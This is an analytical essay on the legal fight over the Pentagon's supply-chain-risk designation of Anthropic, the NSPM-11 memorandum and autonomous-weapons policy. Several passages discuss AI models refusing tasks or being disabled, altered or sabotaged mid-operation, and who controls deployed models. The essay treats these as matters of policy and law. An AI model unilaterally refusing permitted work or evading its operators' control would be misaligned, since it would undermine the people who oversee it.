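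### What the designation forbids

Hegseth's post on X went much further than the law allowed. In court the government conceded that no statute let him ban contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic, and it did not defend that part of his order.

Government lawyers also told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for commercial customers and other federal agencies. They could even use it as a general tool to write software for a Pentagon national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Those assurances covered just one of Hegseth's two designations, and only the other is still in force. That one bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work on covered systems but lets them do other business with Anthropic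 and keep their military contracts, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend explained in April.

An aerospace company could therefore use Claude for its airline customers but not in a targeting system it builds for the Air Force. Contractors might avoid Claude altogether rather than keep the two kinds of work separate. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by at least half and cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

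### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and each sends challenges to a different court. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its D.C. Circuit brief that the statutes are separate authorities. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that under the 2018 law, a company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. No other court can review the decision. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

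| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 provision on Pentagon purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, nos. 26-1049 and 26-1162 |
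| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

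### The California ruling: retaliation

Lin decided the case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for protected speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it notice and a chance to respond beforehand.

Lin found evidence of retaliation largely in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, Michael attributed the rise in risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying anything publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and raised no supply chain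 concern. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that, if so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

She also found that the statute did not apply to Anthropic, because it was aimed at covert acts rather than open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth asserted that nothing less drastic would work, but there was no sign that anyone had considered the alternatives. Michael had written the risk assessment, which regulations assigned to the under secretary for intelligence.

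Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation and argued instead that the company might sabotage the model through an update. But the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black-box model.

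Lin found further signs of pretext in Michael's "very close" email and in the government's interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. News reports in April indicated that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. The email is the stronger evidence, because it is hard to see why Michael would hurry to sign a contract with a likely saboteur, whereas an agency might trust a supplier's model to find software flaws and still not want it in a weapon.

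Lin sided with Anthropic only in part. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling: no bad motive needed

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began from the principle that courts owe the Pentagon more deference on national security. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains his reading of the 2018 law, in which to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skillfully, and to "deny" a function can mean declining to allow it. Under those definitions, the law can cover a supplier that is neither hostile nor secretive. The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the test was the company's conduct rather than its motives.

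The majority upheld the blacklisting even though Anthropic had no kill switch. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the majority noted that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also let Hegseth make a "clean break" with Anthropic, because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have caused delay and uncertainty.

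On free speech, the majority found that Hegseth excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. Hegseth had tied his threat to that term three days before he carried it out, which supports the finding, but the finding explains less well the complaints about publicity in Michael's memo. The majority also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later received the supporting documents, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

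Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny. Both courts can therefore be right about their statutes. Their views of Hegseth's motive are much harder to reconcile, because he made both designations on the same day for the same reasons.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. On that reading, a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product is not committing such acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

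Her warning seems to be an accurate reading of the majority's decision. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued that the decision confuses ordinary licensing terms with security threats. A defense secretary must still make formal findings, and courts can review them, but under this ruling a supplier's honesty about its limits is no defense.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with precedent and with Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case. Since 2018 the full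 court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases, but that is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. The parties had not settled by mid-November.

### The terms other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a new Pentagon deal just as the break with Anthropic became public. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer" that both sides had agreed to. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called this layer "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just won the business Anthropic was losing, so his remark is poor evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

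A vendor's safeguard is comparable to Anthropic's limits only if it would stop a use that government lawyers had approved. A contract that repeats current law adds nothing to "any lawful use", and one that locks in today's rules would matter only if the government later loosened them. A model trained to refuse certain tasks could do more, because it would refuse them even where the vendor cannot see the prompts. But under the D.C. Circuit's definitions, such a model would fit the description of a supply chain risk better than Anthropic's written limits did, because the model itself would withhold a function in the middle of an operation.

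### Who should decide

The best argument for the Pentagon is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a defense secretary's budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. If a vendor's policy determines which lawful operations the military can carry out, a private company is making part of defense policy. There is also a practical problem, because "mass surveillance" has no precise boundary and a commander using several companies' models can't stop to work out how each company would draw it. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to a vendor supplying a critical system and keeping control over its lawful uses.

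This is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy another model. Amodei accepted this and repeatedly offered to help with the transition. It is a weaker reason for the designation, which also restricts what other companies can put into their products. The government answered that Claude would otherwise return through subcontractors. That is a real problem, but Michael's memo did not mention it, and Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with it. An early Lawfare analysis similarly granted that Claude raised concerns about vendor reliability but argued that the designation exceeded the statute.

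Anthropic's case is strongest on weapons. A developer knows a lot about how its model fails, and if it believes the model will misidentify targets, it has good reason not to supply it for that purpose. However, the Pentagon runs its own tests and knows far more about combat. A limit based on reliability should also end once a model is reliable enough.

The surveillance limit rests on a different kind of claim, that the law has fallen behind the technology. Amodei may well be right about that, but what the government should be allowed to learn about its citizens is a political question, and Anthropic has no public mandate to settle it. The company can reply that it only declined to take part, and that Congress could still pass a law and the Pentagon could still buy from another supplier.

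The effect of a company's refusal depends on whether the Pentagon has other capable suppliers. If Claude were the only adequate model, Anthropic's limits would come close to the veto Hegseth described. With several capable suppliers, a refusal does little to hinder the military or protect the public, because the Pentagon can run the same surveillance program on another company's model. Trump acted before the courts settled the matter. His June memorandum ordered agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

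## Trump's June 2026 memorandum

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, two days after Anthropic's request for the Pentagon to reconsider the supply chain risk designation was denied. Section 3 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which ended the Framework, including its nine prohibitions and its safeguards for high-impact AI. Trump gave officials 90 days to write new rules but did not keep the old ones in force in the meantime. Agencies may have kept using their internal Biden-era procedures, because he told them to revise those only after the new guidance came out.

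### The four pillars

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out Trump's policy under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. For adoption, agencies must look for missions that AI could improve, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Adaptation means starting with commercial or open-source products, and customizing or building AI in-house where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

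Assurance requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing when conditions change. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behavior toward set objectives, and controllable if they can monitor and correct it. Agencies must test AI systems across all national security work, whereas the Framework had reserved its detailed testing rules for high-impact AI. But all four terms describe how well AI serves its operators. The Framework also required agencies to check for harm to other people, such as a model making more mistakes about some demographic groups.

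Under the accountability pillar, agencies may not use AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance at every level. The surveillance clause adds little, since the law already prohibited such surveillance. The ban on ideological bias is newer, but Trump did not define the term, so agencies have to decide which models are biased.

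### Vendors' control over AI in the field

The dispute with Anthropic shaped the assurance pillar more than the others. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

A company that runs a model on its own servers could cut off an agency's access during an operation, or replace the model overnight with a version that behaves differently. The agency could prevent this by running a copy on government computers and testing each update before installing it. A contract clause is weaker because it forbids the company to interfere but leaves it able to. The strongest argument for the rule is that a hacker who breaks into the company may be able to do anything the company can do to a deployed model.

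Anthropic may already have met much of this requirement, since it gave unrebutted evidence in the California case that it could not alter or shut down a deployed model. But an agency could plausibly argue that training a model to refuse certain tasks gives its maker the capability to "prevent use of" the system.

Trump also ordered agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The order covers subcontractors, so a company could not resume supplying the government through another contractor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* described the targets as companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. That is a reasonable guess at the purpose, but the text is broader and vaguer. It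 does not include the phrase "any lawful use", and a company that only asks for a limit during negotiations has not clearly violated any pillar, though an agency head could still call the limit an unnecessary barrier to deployment.

Under NSPM-11, agency heads may grant a waiver to keep such a company as a supplier for up to a year if national security requires it, for example to test its models, share threat intelligence or meet an urgent operational need. They must personally report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Waivers under the Framework had instead let agencies skip safeguards.

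### What replaced the Framework

| Subject | NSM-25 and the Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine specific prohibitions, most of them qualified | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact AI | A dozen minimum practices, which agencies could waive | No such category, though a later governance policy could restore it |
| Nuclear decisions | A human had to remain in decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | No provision in the public text |
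| Surveillance | No ban on mass surveillance; narrow limits on profiling and biometric inference | A ban on surveillance that is unauthorized or unlawful |
| Testing | Realistic tests of high-impact AI; voluntary tests of frontier models | Tests of AI in all national security systems, with standard methods to follow |
| Public reporting | Annual waiver counts, redacted oversight reports and additions to the lists of uses | None specified; the governance policy must contain reporting requirements |
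| Vendors | Easier entry for new companies; vendors described their training data | Multiple vendors, no power to disable systems, termination for repeated violations |
| Allies | Joint work on international rules | A strategy for sharing findings about foreign AI threats |

The omission of nuclear weapons does not show that Trump wants AI to decide whether to use them. The Pentagon committed to human control of those decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, before the Framework existed, so rescinding the Framework did not directly cancel that commitment. But the review was a policy statement by Biden's Pentagon, and a later administration can abandon it.

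Some of the other lost prohibitions matter little because the Constitution and civil rights law still forbid much of the discrimination and suppression of speech that the Framework banned. The losses matter more where Biden's limits went beyond existing law, as they did on emotion detection, inferring religion or politics from biometrics, and final decisions on immigration. NSPM-11 contains no equivalent limits, although privacy and constitutional law may still restrict particular uses.

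Much of the industrial program resembles Biden's. Trump ordered a plan for secure computing facilities, shared data and models for security agencies, and partnerships to protect companies' models from theft. The partnerships also cover malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He called for a reserve of outside AI experts who could help the government when needed. But he left out Biden's priority of attracting foreign AI workers.

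### The insider-threat tool under the new rules

Under NSPM-11, an intelligence agency that wants to use a commercial model to flag possible insider threats no longer has to classify the tool as high-impact, show in writing that its benefits outweigh its risks, tell employees if AI contributed to their dismissal, or offer them human review. The agency must still respect the Constitution, so it probably could not flag people solely for attending a protest. But it could add a feature that infers anger from employees' messages, if no other law prohibited it.

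The agency would still have to test the tool. But a reliable system under NSPM-11 is one that performs "as required", and the agency sets the requirement. If the agency required only that the tool catch 90 percent of threats, a tool that did so would pass even if it also flagged about 100 innocent colleagues.

NSPM-11 would improve one part of the process by preventing the vendor from quietly replacing the tested model with a new version that flagged different people. However, if the vendor repeatedly enforced terms that forbade monitoring employees' emotions, the agency might treat that as grounds for ending the contract.

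Many of the lost safeguards could return through the new governance policy, which the interagency Committee on National Security Systems had to write with the budget director. Trump told them to align it with M-25-21, his rules for civilian AI, "to the extent appropriate". A decision to fire someone would probably count as high-impact under those rules, so the agency would again have to assess the tool, monitor it and offer an appeal. Employees might still never learn that AI had flagged them, because M-25-21 does not require notice.

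Aligning the two sets of rules would also reduce what an agency could gain by attaching a security purpose to an ordinary policing tool, a problem critics raised in 2024, because similar safeguards would apply either way. But the phrase "to the extent appropriate" lets officials keep a large gap between the two sets.

### Whether Biden's policy created single-vendor dependence

Trump blamed previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". In its fact sheet, the White House said that NSM-25 itself had fostered them.

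The text of Biden's memorandum does not support that charge. Section 4.1(e) called for purchasing rules that would help companies without experienced contracting teams compete. Planning for the 2025 contracts with four AI companies also reportedly began under Biden.

There was still some reason to worry about dependence on Anthropic. The company had brought Claude to classified networks early, through Palantir. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, he gave them six months, which suggests the Pentagon could not replace it quickly. But Trump had been in office for 13 months by then, and the dependence probably had more to do with which company had prepared for classified work than with anything Biden ordered. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy eight companies' AI on classified networks, which should reduce its dependence on any one of them.

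### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

Biden had left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, and Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update it. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

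The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. The Pentagon may develop and use both kinds. A Pentagon official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive is less strict than that.

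Most autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the military fields it, a second review is held with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The developers must also test the weapon against realistic enemy countermeasures. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further input from an operator.

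For example, a drone that searches a valley for enemy radars and attacks any it finds would normally need both reviews. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision would not, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that target objects to defend crewed ships from urgent attacks. Both weapons would still need to undergo testing.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover software that only recommends targets. NOTUS reported that such uses of AI drew scrutiny early in the war with Iran, after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS did not establish that AI had chosen the school. The Framework had required rigorous testing and trained oversight for AI that estimates civilian casualties before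 a strike, and neither the directive nor NSPM-11 specifically replaces that rule. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive also binds only the Pentagon, not the CIA.

The new version of the directive had to fit all four pillars and support the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, but Trump did not tell Hegseth whether to loosen or tighten it. Hegseth could cite the call to remove barriers to justify fewer reviews, and the demand for reliable and controllable systems to justify more testing. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because of disagreement over which weapons count as autonomous.

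The revision was due on 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. Congress should still learn of any change, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days and explain the reasons. Trump's memorandum could not repeal that law or later ones that require annual reports on autonomous weapons through 2029 and notice of any waiver under the directive.

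Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together by October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. This plan makes any delay in changing the directive matter more, because its 2023 rules would apply to any armed drones the command fielded until he changes it.

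The governance policy and a classified annex were also due on 3 September, and standard testing methods on 3 October. Trump did not require officials to publish the policy, and they were to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate", after White House review. A lack of publication therefore doesn't show that officials missed these deadlines.

### Reactions and Congress's defense bill

The administration presented NSPM-11 as a way to speed up adoption without weakening responsibility. In the fact sheet, the White House described a line of accountability from the public through the elected president to military personnel. The best argument for this approach is that a specific person answers for each decision. Under the Framework, by contrast, an official could complete every required form and still approve a poor system. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful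 Steps*, Giovanni Rocco welcomed the memorandum on behalf of the advocacy group ARI, particularly its plans to update military AI policies and recruit technical talent.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, gave a similarly favorable account for the Council on Foreign Relations. He thought the government had accepted its dependence on technology it could not build and was using contracts and testing to make that technology trustworthy. In his view, Trump had brought testing in-house, whereas Biden relied on a civilian standards body and voluntary cooperation. This understates Biden's policy, under which agencies tested their own high-impact systems and the NSA and Energy Department conducted classified tests. Nguyen was more persuasive in pointing out that Trump had prohibited unlawful surveillance without settling whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress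 should decide the limits. He wanted Congress to write them into law.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, was less worried about the weapons revision than about the people enforcing the wider policy. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But in the Council's article he argued that accountability works only if officials respect institutional checks, and he doubted that everyone in the Trump administration would. This is a serious weakness in NSPM-11, because accountability within the chain of command does little to prevent misuse if senior officials approve of it.

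The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that agencies had lost their concrete instructions for protecting rights. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticized the references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. The wording does not remove those protections, since Trump separately required agencies to follow the Constitution and the law, but it could lead an agency to overlook them when writing its own rules.

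Senator Warren objected mainly to the contracts rather than to NSPM-11. In July she wrote to the Pentagon and seven of the companies with new classified-network agreements (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026). She argued that permitting all lawful uses "leaves the door wide open" to civilian harm and violations of civil liberties, and asked the companies to publish their contracts in full. She also questioned the choice of Reflection AI, which had not publicly released a model. Her request for the contracts has merit, because without them the public can't tell whether any company obtained meaningful limits.

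Three days before signing NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for government review of the most advanced models. Warren called it a "free pass" for AI companies in a June letter seeking Senate hearings, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported.

Congress's defense bill for fiscal 2027 could settle some of these questions. The Senate version, as NOTUS described it in June before it reached the floor, would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also bar the use of AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill did not specify what that judgment would involve, so it would leave the Pentagon much of the discretion it has under Directive 3000.09. The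 Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

These provisions would restore some of what Biden had ordered, but as statute, which a president could not rescind alone. They would also narrow every contract that permits any lawful use, because any use Congress banned would no longer be lawful.
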